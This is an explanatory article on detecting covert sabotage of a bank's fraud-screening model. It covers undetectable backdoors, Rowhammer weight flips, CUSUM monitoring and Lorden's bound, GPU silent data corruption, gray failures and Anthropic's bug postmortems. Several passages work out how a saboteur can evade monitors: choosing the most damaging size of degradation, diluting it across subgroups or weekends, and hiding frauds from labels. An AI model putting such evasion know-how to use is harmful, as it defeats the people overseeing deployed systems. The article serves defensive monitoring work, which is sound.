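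A deliberately flipped bit can look exactly like an accidental memory error. The weight file on disk still matches its original, and restarting the server clears the problem by reloading clean weights.

The main defence NVIDIA recommends is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that it can detect and repair small errors. *GPUThor* (2026) argues that this memory is not secure. Its attacks caused up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier attacks on GPUs, and more flips make it more likely that several will fall close together and exceed what the memory can repair. More flips should also give an attacker a wider choice of weights to alter.

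*GPUThor* also cites earlier work in which Rowhammer on a GPU gave attackers control of the whole computer. That may matter more for covert sabotage than damaging weights one bit at a time, because the attacker could open the settings file and change 0.80 to 0.82.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Suppose the bank hires an outside company to train its screen and wants to check the finished model for a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases no practical test can detect one. Using a secret key, the company can slightly change almost any input to get the verdict it wants.

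"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Take any test that examines a model and either raises an alarm or doesn't. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

| P(alarm, given a backdoored model) − P(alarm, given a clean model) | is negligible

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. The difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any power of that length. With a long enough key, a bank that ran an efficient test would learn practically nothing.

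The proof has two parts, which make different assumptions. One applies to any classifier, but only when the tester can only submit inputs and see the answers. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security does. Under that assumption, the tester cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. Someone who could read the model's code might still spot the backdoor.

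Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for a narrower range of models. Even a tester who sees all the weights and the training data cannot tell whether the company has tampered with the model. The company trains on honest data with the standard algorithm and alters only the random numbers the algorithm uses. The proof covers certain simple models built from random features, including a basic kind of neural network, but not every large network in use today. It assumes that particular mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve, which cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved.

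The theorem is less useful to a saboteur who wants the screen to miss slightly more of every kind of fraud. An undetectable backdoor must leave the verdicts on ordinary payments unchanged, but a large enough test can measure a general rise in the miss rate. The theorem also covers only tests of the finished model, so the bank could still check a signature on the weights or recompute the training.

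A later paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it or even knowing whether there is one. For example, the plant's bearing model should predict 0.8 degrees for each unit of load, or 3.2 degrees at load 4. Suppose a backdoored model gives the right answer almost everywhere but predicts 4.5 degrees at load 4.

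To get the answer for load 4 without asking about it, the engineer picks a random number, say 1.7, and asks the model about loads 5.7 and 1.7. The answers are 4.56 and 1.36, and the difference is 3.2. This subtraction gives the right answer for any random number because the true relationship is a straight line through zero. The attacker can't predict which loads the engineer will ask about, and if one of them has another false answer, the engineer will correct the error by repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the middle result.

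Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved versions of this for many variables, for polynomials, and for some rules that a few simple repeating patterns closely approximate. Their proofs make assumptions about the true answers, which the attacker doesn't control, rather than about the model. But these assumptions are strong, and there is little reason to think fraud follows such a simple rule.

The method also needs a model that is right about most inputs, because it removes hidden exceptions but doesn't correct a bias across all inputs. If the engineer applied it to the earlier poisoned bearing line, which has a slope of 1.06, subtracting the two answers would give 4.24 degrees at load 4, the same value the poisoned line predicts directly.

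## How small changes lengthen the time to detection

A general rise in the bank's miss rate leaves some evidence in every day's figures, so the bank can detect it by looking at enough days, though one is too few. If the screen normally misses 10% of 100 frauds a day, it misses ten on average, with a standard deviation of three, and about three days in ten will bring 12 or more misses even without an attack. But an average of 12 misses a day over 100 days would be almost impossible by chance.

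How long the bank takes to detect a change depends on the size of the change, the monitor the bank uses and how many false alarms it accepts. For now, suppose that the bank learns at once whether each payment was fraudulent, and that the screen misses frauds at random, each independently of the others.

### A limit on each day's count

*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes Walter Shewhart's charts for factory quality control as influential in the 1920s and 1930s. These charts compare each new reading with a fixed limit and raise an alarm if the reading is beyond it.

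The bank wants a false alarm interval, the average time between alarms when nothing is wrong, of at least 1,000 days. Setting the alarm at 20 or more misses would give an interval of only 505 days, while raising the limit to 21 gives about 1,238 days, so the bank chooses 21.

If a saboteur raises the miss rate to 12%, the chance of 21 or more misses on a given day rises from 0.08% to 0.73%. The first alarm then comes after 138 days on average. The lower limit of 20 would shorten this to 68 days but more than double the bank's false alarms. Total failure causes 100 misses on the first day, which triggers an alarm under either limit.

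The chart is slow to detect small changes because it judges each day's count separately. If the bank counts 17, 18, 16 and 19 misses on four consecutive days, no alarm sounds, although such a run is very unlikely at a miss rate of 10%. According to lecture slides from the University of the Aegean, judging only the current reading is fine for large, abrupt shifts but ignores useful information in recent readings.

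### Adding up the evidence

The CUSUM chart, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, keeps that information in a running sum, W. After each fraud, the bank updates it with the rule

W(n) = the larger of 0 and W(n−1) + Z(n)

Z is a score for the latest fraud. To look for a rise from 10% to 12%, the bank uses

- Z = ln(0.12 / 0.10) = 0.182 if the screen missed the fraud
- Z = ln(0.88 / 0.90) = −0.0225 if the screen caught it

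A miss is 1.2 times as likely under this sabotage as in normal operation, and its score is the logarithm of that ratio. One miss raises the sum about as much as eight catches lower it. In normal operation the screen makes nine catches for every miss, so the sum tends to fall and stays near zero. The sabotage reduces this to 7.3 catches per miss, so the sum rises by about 0.21 a day on average. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes this change in the average score, from negative to positive, as a fundamental property for building such monitors.

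Without the floor at zero, the sum would fall further every day the screen worked properly. If an attack began after several good years, the sum would first have to climb all the way back to zero before it could start rising toward an alarm.

An alarm limit of 5.33 gives the CUSUM chart a false alarm interval of 1,000 days. After the sabotage begins, this chart takes about 21 days on average to raise an alarm, compared with 138 days for the daily chart. The table gives the results for other miss rates, with the CUSUM chart tuned to each rate.

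| Miss rate | Average time to alarm, daily limit | Average time to alarm, CUSUM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (false alarms) | 1,238 days | 1,000 days |
| 11% | 377 days | 57 days |
| 12% | 138 days | 21 days |
| 15% | 15 days | 5 days |
| 100% | The first day | Five frauds, or 72 minutes |

When set to detect total failure, the CUSUM chart raises an alarm after five misses in a row. A healthy screen misses five in a row about once in 111,000 frauds, or once in 1,111 days at 100 frauds a day. If those frauds are spread evenly over the day, a screen that fails completely triggers the alarm within 72 minutes.

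SigmaXL, a maker of statistical software, gives a similar comparison for readings that follow a bell curve. When the average moves by one standard deviation, a CUSUM chart takes an average of 9.93 readings to detect the change, while a Shewhart chart takes 43.89.

A real bank wouldn't know in advance how large a change to look for, but a chart set up for the wrong size isn't much slower. A chart set up to detect a rise to 12% would take about 66 days to detect a rise to 11%, and about six days to detect a rise to 15%. Charts set up for those exact rises would take 57 and five days.

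### Lorden's bound on the delay

Better statistics can't do much to shorten these delays. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, established how fast any monitor can be for a given false alarm interval. Let γ be that interval, counted in cases, and let D be the average information in one case after the change. Then for long intervals

shortest possible delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

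The delay here is the average when the attack starts at the moment that makes detection slowest. For a CUSUM chart, that is when the sum is at zero.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula intuitively. Each case supplies D units of evidence, and a monitor has to collect ln(γ) units before it stops if it is to keep false alarms rare enough. For the fraud screen, with a normal miss rate of p₀ and a new one of p₁,

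D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

This is just the average score on the CUSUM chart after the change. For a rise from 10% to 12% it is 0.0021 per fraud. For small changes it is close to

D ≈ (p₁ − p₀)² / (2 p₀ (1 − p₀))

so halving the change leaves about a quarter of the information in each case. That square is the main reason a small change takes so long to find.

With γ at 100,000 frauds, Lorden's formula gives a detection delay of 11.5 / 0.0021, or about 5,480 frauds, which take 55 days. The CUSUM chart detects the change in only 21 days. The formula describes the delay as the false alarm interval grows without limit while the change stays the same size, so it greatly overestimates the delay for a change this small and an interval of 1,000 days.

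Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, worked out what happens when the change is very small. In their version, ln(γ) becomes ln(γD₀), where D₀ is the information per case before the change, here 0.0020. That lowers the estimate to 25 days. The reason is roughly that a single fraud hardly moves the sum, which needs hundreds of cases to rise or fall noticeably. So 100,000 frauds give chance far fewer than 100,000 separate opportunities to cause a false alarm, and the limit doesn't have to be so high. The delays for small changes in the table come from two fuller formulas, in which h is the alarm limit:

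false alarm interval ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / D₀

delay ≈ (e^(−h) + h − 1) / D

Ramtin and his co-authors proved that these long-standing approximations become exact as the change shrinks and the false alarm interval grows. Their proof needs conditions that hold when each case has only a few possible outcomes, such as a miss or a catch.

Lorden proved that the CUSUM chart approaches the shortest possible worst-case delay as the interval between false alarms grows. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, George Moustakides showed in 1986 that it achieves the shortest delay for every false alarm interval. A bank that uses the chart properly can't get a shorter worst-case delay from the same data without accepting more false alarms. The result assumes that cases are independent and that the bank knows the miss rate both before and after the change. Neither assumption fully holds for real fraud, so actual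 delays will probably be longer.

The bank could detect the rise to 12% sooner by accepting more false alarms. With one every 100 days instead of every 1,000, detection would take about 11 days, while with one every 10,000 days it would take about 31. Each tenfold increase in the interval between false alarms adds only about ten days because the delay grows with the interval's logarithm. With the daily chart, doubling the interval doubled the delay. But false alarms also take up investigators' time, and a team that has repeatedly found nothing wrong may investigate the next alarm less carefully.

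A larger number of cases also speeds up detection, because detection depends on the number of frauds rather than the number of days. A bank with 1,000 frauds a day would detect the rise to 12% in about three days, while a bank with one a day would need about 345 days. A system that makes few decisions is therefore easier to degrade unnoticed, even if each decision matters more.

More information per case also shortens the time to detection. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* applies the same theory to detecting when a language model starts making things up. It estimates that measurements taken as the model writes carry about 3.5 units of information per token, more than 1,600 times as much as one fraud carries about the rise to 12%. Lorden's formula then implies that a monitor with one false alarm per 100,000 tokens could react within three or four tokens. The estimate assumes that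 the measurements follow bell curves, but the difference is so large that it would remain even if the estimate were well off.

### Harm before the alarm

Besides the delay, the bank wants to know how many extra frauds get through before the alarm. This is the number of extra misses per day multiplied by the delay in days.

| Miss rate | Extra misses a day | Average delay, CUSUM | Extra misses before the alarm |
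| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10.1% | 0.1 | 548 days | 55 |
| 10.3% | 0.3 | 243 days | 73 |
| 11% | 1 | 57 days | 57 |
| 12% | 2 | 21 days | 41 |
| 15% | 5 | 5 days | 25 |
| 100% | 90 | 72 minutes | 4 or 5 |

Between the bottom row of the table and the 10.3% row, smaller sabotage does more total damage before it is detected. When the attacker halves the daily harm, each case carries a quarter of the information, so detection usually takes more than twice as long. A saboteur who lets through one extra fraud every three days gets about 16 times as many through in total as one who switches the screen off.

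Below 10.3% the pattern reverses, and the total harm falls as the change shrinks. The daily harm approaches zero, while the delay levels off near 1,000 days, the average time before even a healthy screen sets off an alarm. At 10.1%, an alarm after 548 days wouldn't be much use, because the bank expects a false alarm every 1,000 days on average and investigators would have little reason to believe this one.

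Ramtin and colleagues call an attacker covert when the detection delay grows in proportion to the false alarm interval, and they show that the most damaging attack lies at the boundary of the covert region. Damage here is the shift in the average multiplied by the delay, so the maximum damage grows with the square root of the interval. If the bank lengthened its interval from 1,000 to 4,000 days, the worst attack would do twice as much damage, about 146 extra misses. The attacker in their model knows the interval and chooses the change to suit it. An insider might know the interval, but an outsider would have to guess.

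The model also favours the bank by assuming that the chart is set up for exactly the change the attacker makes. If the chart were set up for 12% and the attacker chose 10.3%, detection would take about 360 days instead of 243, and about 108 extra frauds would get through.

The system's lifetime also limits the damage. If the bank replaces the whole screen once a year, a rise to 10.1% will usually go undetected until the replacement, but it can let through only 37 extra frauds by then. The attacker gains nothing by making a change this small even smaller, since it is already likely to go undetected and a smaller one would let through fewer frauds.

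### The 30-day wait for ground truth

In fact the bank takes about 30 days to learn that a transaction was fraudulent, and the CUSUM chart can't count a missed fraud before then. Detecting the rise to 12% therefore takes about 51 days instead of 21, and 101 extra frauds get through instead of 41.

The wait adds 30 days whatever the size of the change, so it adds more harm when the attack is larger. A rise to 15% would take 35 days to detect and let through 175 extra frauds, while a rise to 11% would take 87 days and let through 87. The smaller attack is therefore no longer the more harmful one when ground truth is delayed. If the bank had no other source of information, total failure would do the most harm, with 2,700 extra missed frauds in 30 days.

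The bank also knows immediately how many payments the screen blocks. In the example, a working screen blocks 290 payments a day, of which 90 are fraudulent and 200 are legitimate. If the screen fails completely, the blocks stop. If blocks are equally likely at any time of day, a working screen would go 63 minutes without one only about once in 1,000 days, so the bank can raise an alarm after about an hour, without waiting to confirm any fraud.

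The number of blocked payments is a poor signal of a small change. When the screen misses two more frauds a day, blocks fall from 290 to 288, but chance alone moves the daily number by about 17 in either direction. The table compares a CUSUM chart of confirmed frauds with one of blocked payments, each set to give one false alarm every 1,000 days on average.

| Miss rate | Alarm from confirmed frauds | Alarm from the number of blocks | Extra misses before the earlier alarm |
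| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11% | 87 days | 385 days | 87 |
| 12% | 51 days | 206 days | 101 |
| 15% | 35 days | 67 days | 175 |
| 20% | 32 days | 24 days | 242 |
| 100% | 30 days | 1 hour | 4 |

For rises of up to 15%, waiting for the true outcomes is still quicker than watching the number of blocks. At 20% the number of blocks gives the earlier alarm, and for larger changes it soon becomes much faster. An attacker facing both charts would do best with a rise between 15% and 20%, and might get roughly 200 extra frauds through. This estimate is rougher than the others, partly because either chart might raise an alarm early by chance.

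These figures qualify the case for covert sabotage. The most harmful attack on this bank is larger than the smallest one but still far from total failure, and it does many times as much damage as total failure would. The attacker needs the largest change that doesn't show up in anything the bank can see before the labels arrive.

The detection times estimated for the number of blocks are also optimistic, because they assume that the number varies only by chance. Real payments rise and fall with weekends, paydays and holidays. Unless the bank can correct for all of these patterns, the chart will take longer to detect a change, and the attacker can make a larger one without being detected sooner.

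Some sabotage changes the number of blocks much more than the miss rate. The insider's higher threshold also reduced wrongful blocks, so total blocks fell from 290 to 258, a drop that a CUSUM chart would detect in about four days. An attacker who anticipated this chart would choose another method, such as adding a few accounts to the list of exempt customers.

### Dilution

So far the attacker has made the screen slightly worse at detecting every kind of fraud. Suppose instead that 5% of frauds use one particular type of account, and the attacker raises the miss rate on those from 10% to 50%. The overall miss rate becomes

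0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 50% = 12%

On a chart of all frauds, this looks the same as the general decline, so detection would again take 21 days once the bank had the labels. If the bank were charting this group separately, detection would take about three days, even with only five frauds a day, because each one carries over 200 times as much information.

Dilution also happens when the bank adds together different kinds of error. If it monitors accuracy over all 10,000 payments, it counts ten missed frauds and 200 wrongly blocked payments on an ordinary day, or 210 errors in total. The sabotage raises this to 212, which lowers accuracy from 97.90% to 97.88%. A CUSUM chart of all errors would need about 171 days to detect the change, eight times as long as a chart of missed frauds, because nearly all of the extra data concerns payments the attacker didn't affect.

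An attacker can spread the harm over time in the same way. If the insider raises the threshold only at weekends, the higher setting applies for about 60 of the week's 168 hours. The average miss rate is then 10.7%, and a chart of missed frauds takes about 90 days to detect the change. Fewer frauds get through per week than with a permanent change, but more get through before the alarm, about 64 compared with 41. Both figures exclude the wait for labels. A chart that tracked weekends separately would detect this attack sooner.

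### Changes the chart will find, and errors it may never find

Given enough time, the CUSUM chart will detect any lasting rise in the miss rate, however small, because the evidence keeps accumulating. If the miss rate really is 12%, each additional month of data makes bad luck a less likely explanation. Detection can still take a very long time, as the figures for 10.1% show. In this sense, slow degradation differs from outright failure only in how long a bank with good records must wait to detect it.

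The 21-day figure depends on the labels being right. If the two extra frauds a day go through accounts under invented names, so that nobody reports them, the bank will count 98 frauds a day and ten misses, a rate of 10.2%. The chart would then need about 346 days, again not counting the 30-day wait. The rate rises only because the unreported frauds are missing from the total, so if an attacker could also keep the total steady, the chart would show no change.

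The baseline also has to stay fixed, because a normal rate recalculated from recent months would absorb part of the attack.

Monitoring the miss rate for longer does not help to detect a single decisive error. Suppose an attacker wants the screen to pass one payment of $5 million and doesn't care about any other. That miss adds 0.182 to the chart's sum, the same as a missed $50 payment would. The chart raises an alarm when the sum reaches 5.33, which takes at least 30 misses starting from zero. The bank will notice that $5 million is gone, but its screen misses ten frauds on an ordinary day, and the miss rate would not show that somebody had arranged this one.

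A bank that gives more weight to large payments would react more strongly to that loss. But it would also raise more false alarms, because screens that haven't been sabotaged sometimes miss large payments too, and a single miss can't show whether a screen has changed. Lorden's bound concerns a change that persists from case to case, but an attacker who needs only one error can stop after the first.

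## Telling sabotage from drift, bugs and hardware faults

An alarm on the bank's CUSUM chart means that its screen is probably missing more fraud than before, but it doesn't identify the cause. Fraudsters may have changed their methods, an engineer may have released a faulty update, a processor may have started producing errors, or an insider may have raised the threshold. Any of these could increase the miss rate from 10% to 12%.

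Drift is the most familiar cause. NSA and its partners call it natural and expected, and write that it usually starts with small losses of accuracy, which can become large if nobody updates the model. Their examples of what causes drift include a new type of malware that a detector wasn't trained on, and a merger that changes which staff use which data. At the bank, the cause might be a new instant-payment service that customers start using for large sums.

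| Cause | How the decline usually starts | Which cases go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drift | Gradually, or suddenly if a data format changes | Those least like the training data |
| Software fault | With a new release or a changed setting | Those that pass through the faulty code |
| Faulty processor | At any age, off and on, then more often | Some of those handled by one machine |
| Sabotage | However the attacker chooses | Whichever the attacker chooses |

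### Processors that compute wrong results

A damaged processor can return a wrong number without an error message, a problem engineers call silent data corruption. Engineers at Meta and Google published reports on it in 2021. Meta found it in about one machine in 1,000, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026).

More recent field data comes from training large language models, which uses thousands of GPUs for weeks. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that ran on ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, a rate of about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure.

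*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a second study at ByteDance, examined 23 defective GPUs. It reports that the usual stress tests miss more than 60% of such devices. Only a quarter of the faults showed up in tests before the GPUs went into service, while 40% appeared after about a year. Once a GPU began making errors, it usually made more over time, so a worn-out chip could produce the same slow decline as drift.

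Error counters, clock speeds and temperatures looked the same on defective GPUs as on healthy ones. One defective GPU made errors smaller than 0.001, and only when the input numbers fell within certain ranges.

Engineers therefore tend to suspect their software first, and can spend days or weeks looking for a bug that isn't there. In one case they restarted a training job ten times from the same saved state, and the model's training error jumped in six of the runs, at a different point each time. A software bug would normally cause the jump at the same point, so they took the machines offline and looked for a defective GPU. Software bugs can also look like hardware faults. Lei's detector once raised an alarm because the training software had read invalid data and written its results to the wrong part of memory.

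The pattern of errors sometimes shows that hardware caused them. Lei and colleagues found that the wrong values in one large table of results fell at regular intervals, mostly in runs of four, and traced them to a single unit on the chip. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports similar regularity in simulated circuit faults, where single flipped bits were in the minority. A single flipped bit is therefore slightly more suspicious than a regular pattern, but Lei's team also found one that came from faulty memory.

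These counts are probably too low. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out that a faulty GPU can distort a model's weights while the training error looks normal, so nobody records an incident. But Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) note that some corruption behaves like harmless noise. The rates also come from very large training jobs. A fraud screen that runs on 20 servers will rarely have a faulty processor, and one bad server would have to miss half the frauds it handled to raise the overall miss rate to 12%.

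### Faults that users see and monitors don't

The bank's customers may notice a fault before its engineers do. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) examines incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It defines gray failure as a state in which at least one user observes that the system is unhealthy while the system's own monitor shows it as healthy.

| | Users see no problem | Users see a problem |
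| --- | --- | --- |
| **Monitor shows no problem** | Normal operation, or a fault too small to matter yet | Gray failure |
| **Monitor shows a problem** | Early warning or false alarm | Ordinary failure, and repairs begin |

In one type of incident, customers' virtual machines had severe network problems, caused, for example, by a driver bug. Azure's monitor still received each machine's heartbeat, a regular signal that the machine was running, because that signal travelled by a different route. Nobody repaired the fault until a customer complained.

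In another incident, a bug hid the fact that a storage server was short of space. The storage management software kept sending data to the server until the server crashed, then restarted it and sent more. Eventually the software took the server out of service, which put more load on the others, and they began to fail in the same way.

Even after people agree that something is wrong, they may disagree about where the fault is. Huang and colleagues describe cases where a virtual machine crashed because it couldn't reach its disk. The fault could have been in computing, storage or the network, and teams blamed each other because none had clear evidence.

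A gray failure can have any cause, and a covert saboteur tries to create one and keep it going. Huang and colleagues describe a typical progression from small faults that the system suppresses, to a decline that users notice, to a complete failure that the monitor also detects. A memory leak, in which a program gradually uses up a computer's memory, follows this pattern. A saboteur would want to stop before complete failure. The early variant of Stuxnet did this by limiting the pressure in the centrifuges.

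### Anthropic's three bugs

Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude language models, had three overlapping faults in August and September 2025. The dates and figures below come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

| Fault | Began | Fixed | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August | 4 September | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour |
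| A wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | 2 September | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
| New code exposed a bug in a compiler | 25 August | 4–12 September | The model sometimes dropped the most likely next word |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. It had identified all the causes by 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared, according to the status page *Model output quality* (2025). The fix for the first bug didn't reach every customer who used Claude through Amazon's cloud until 18 September.

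The first bug became much worse on 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers. Complaints rose sharply that day, but nobody immediately connected them to the change. The bug also affected users unevenly, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later messages in the same conversation go there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong server. Others saw nothing wrong, so the reports contradicted each other.

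Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. In a hypothetical case where a request to the wrong server has a 60% chance of a good answer instead of 90%, sending 0.8% of requests there would lower the overall rate from 90% to 89.76%. The score on a test of 1,000 questions varies by about one percentage point by chance. A test that went straight to a correctly configured server wouldn't show even that drop, which makes this a gray failure in Huang's sense. Anthropic has since decided to run its evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

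Privacy rules also slowed the engineers down by limiting their access to the conversations in which Claude had made errors. The compiler bug was even harder to diagnose, because the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Its behaviour also depended on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there anyway.

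Only Anthropic could investigate, so outsiders have to take its word that nobody caused the faults deliberately. But its account is detailed and embarrassing enough to be credible, and it describes a compiler bug that Anthropic's engineers reported to the compiler's developers.

A similar decline followed in 2026. The models had not changed, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three separate changes in Claude Code and related products, all resolved by 20 April. Each change affected different users at different times, and complaints continued for six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

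One of the three was a bug. Engineers wanted to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away, but the program kept clearing it at every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful (Willison, 2026). Another was a deliberate change on 4 March, when Anthropic reduced how much reasoning Claude Code did by default because some users were waiting too long for answers. Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, but users disliked the change and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. An honest team misjudged this trade-off between speed and quality, which is similar to the bank's choice between missed frauds and blocked customers.

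### Does a gradual decline mean drift?

If a model's performance changes gradually, NSA and its partners write, "it is more likely that the model is experiencing data drift". They consider an attack more likely if the change is abrupt and dramatic, because attackers "often aim to manipulate the model's performance quickly and significantly".

The agencies are careful not to claim that the speed of a decline is enough to tell drift from deliberate poisoning. CPO Magazine's *CISA, NSA, FBI Issue New Guidelines on AI Data Security* left out that caution and reported that a slow loss of accuracy distinguishes the two.

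Many innocent changes are abrupt. Anthropic's first bug suddenly got worse on 29 August because of a routine change. NSA and its partners list, among the causes of drift, a data field that switches from miles to kilometres, which would immediately make every value in it 1.6 times as large. Attacks can also be gradual, like the boiling-frog attack on network monitoring. The agencies give no figures for how often attackers move quickly, and fast attacks are probably overrepresented among known ones because slow ones are harder to discover.

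Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of innocent declines are gradual, compared with 30% of those caused by sabotage. A gradual decline is then a third as likely under sabotage as under an innocent cause, so it is evidence against sabotage. But if saboteurs read the guidance and all slow down, every case of sabotage will be gradual, and the speed of a decline will barely help to distinguish sabotage from innocent causes. A bank that still closed every gradual case as drift would miss all the sabotage.

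The wrong diagnosis also leads to the wrong repair. The agencies recommend regularly updating a model with current data to deal with drift. If an attacker has poisoned the recent data, this update trains the model on it. If an insider has raised the threshold, retraining doesn't change it. If somebody has altered the weights, replacing them may end the damage but destroy the evidence, unless the bank has kept a copy of the old ones.

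### How much one clue is worth

Most declines are innocent, so even a good clue may leave sabotage unlikely. Let 1 in 1,000 declines be sabotage, and let some clue, such as a change missing from the log, be 20 times as likely under sabotage as otherwise. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × 20 = (1 / 999) × 20 ≈ 0.020

Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 declines are sabotage and the other 99,900 are innocent. If a clue appears in 60% of the sabotage cases and 3% of the innocent ones, it appears in 60 and 2,997 cases respectively. A decline with the clue therefore has about a 2% chance of being sabotage (60 out of 3,057).

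| Share of declines that are sabotage | After one such clue | After two independent clues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 29% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 80% |

The last column applies only if the clues are independent. Two entries missing from the same log are not independent, because one disk error could have deleted both. The bank also doesn't know which row applies to it, because it can't count the sabotage it has mistaken for drift.

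A 2% probability of sabotage is far too low to accuse anyone, but the alarm is worth investigating even if the cause is innocent, because two extra missed frauds a day, at $500 each, cost the bank $1,000 a day. The investigators shouldn't rule out sabotage in advance. That may be difficult after a long series of harmless explanations, as it was for the operators at Natanz, who were used to centrifuges breaking.

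### Finding the cause

A good first step is to run the inputs the bank stored during the decline through a verified copy of the model, with the approved code and settings. Suppose the live screen missed 120 of the last 1,000 confirmed frauds. If the verified copy misses only 100 of the same 1,000, something has changed in the live code, weights, settings or hardware, and investigators can list the 20 payments on which the two disagree. If the insider had raised the threshold from 0.80 to 0.82, those payments would all have scores between the two values.

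This comparison needs far less data than the CUSUM chart. The chart has to separate two extra misses a day from ordinary variation in the frauds, but here both copies receive the same frauds, so that variation cancels out. The investigators don't have to wait 30 days either, because they can compare scores on payments before anyone knows which were fraudulent. Rerunning a weekend's payments would expose a threshold that somebody had raised on Friday and restored on Monday.

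If the verified copy also misses 120, the live screen is doing what the bank approved. The cause must then be the payments, the data about them, or the approved model itself, which an attacker may have poisoned before anyone verified it.

The two copies should give identical scores only if the computation runs the same way each time. Computers round off numbers as they add, so adding them in a different order can change the result slightly. Zheng and colleagues found that moving a training job from 128 GPUs to 64 changed its results more than a faulty GPU did. ByteDance therefore runs its calculations in a fixed order, which cut debugging time by 70% with almost no effect on training speed.

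To test the hardware, investigators can run the same inputs on the suspect machine and on a healthy one. A single match is weak evidence that the suspect machine is sound, because some faults rarely show up. Lei and colleagues ran one small training program 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. If a fault shows up in 2% of runs, investigators need about 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. They also need to test with the real workload. Zheng and colleagues found that many defective GPUs passed general tests and failed only on particular operations and values, and that adding heavy monitoring made two of them produce fewer errors. A faulty GPU can also seem healthy after a restart. One in Lei's study passed every test after a reboot and failed again a month later.

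When the verified model agrees with the live one, the investigators can check the inputs by comparing each source with an independent one. The bank could compare its payment records with those of the receiving banks, or a vendor's list of suspect accounts with an earlier copy. The bank can also group the errors by server, software version, data vendor and time of day. Huang and colleagues used this approach to end arguments between teams. They collected disk failures from many virtual machines, matched them to a map of the network, and could often see which storage cluster or switch the failures had in common.

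The next step is to restore the components one at a time. If the bank reinstalls the code, weights and settings together, the miss rate may return to 10%, but nobody will know which one caused the problem or whether the attacker can change it again. It is better to test each restoration with the stored inputs on a separate machine, because labels for live payments arrive so late that testing on them would take weeks. The investigators should copy each component before replacing it, since the altered version may be the only evidence.

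Restoring one component can also uncover a fault in another. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a different problem, which also hid the compiler bug. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, and the compiler bug began to affect users. An investigator who changed one thing and saw the errors get worse might wrongly conclude that the change was faulty.

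Finally, the investigators can check whether the errors favour anyone. Suppose 5% of frauds use one type of account. If the 20 extra misses were spread at random, about one should involve that type. Eight or more would happen by chance about three times in a million. But if the investigators had searched through 1,000 possible groupings to find this one, the chance of finding a result this unlikely could be as high as 0.3%.

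Innocent faults also produce clusters. Some of the defective GPUs failed only on certain values, and Anthropic's bug affected the same users repeatedly. A fraudster may also have found and exploited an innocent weakness. The order of events can help. If a ring opened 50 accounts of the affected type in the week before the screen began to miss them, its members may have known in advance that it would. A general decline may give no such clue, because a higher threshold helps every fraudster a little.

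Signs that somebody hid a change are better evidence of sabotage than any pattern in the errors. Former colleagues accuse ByteDance's intern of altering a file and then restoring its original date, which a worn-out chip wouldn't do. A threshold that rises every Friday could come from a scheduled program that a manager requested for a good reason, so the investigators still have to find out who set it up and who approved it.

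## Monitoring that can catch a slow decline

The bank's chart of confirmed frauds can't trigger an investigation until customers have reported their losses. Other monitors compare the screen's decisions with its past decisions, with cases whose answers the bank already knows, or with a human auditor's judgement. Industrial plants can also check their sensor readings against each other and against the laws of physics.

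### A second baseline that stays fixed

In the earlier example, an attacker could move an account's baseline from $100 to $160 because the bank updated it after every payment. The bank could keep that moving baseline for everyday alarms, but also store a fixed one from a period it trusts and review any account where the two are at least $30 apart. Chance typically shifts the moving baseline by about $3, so chance alone would almost never cause a review.

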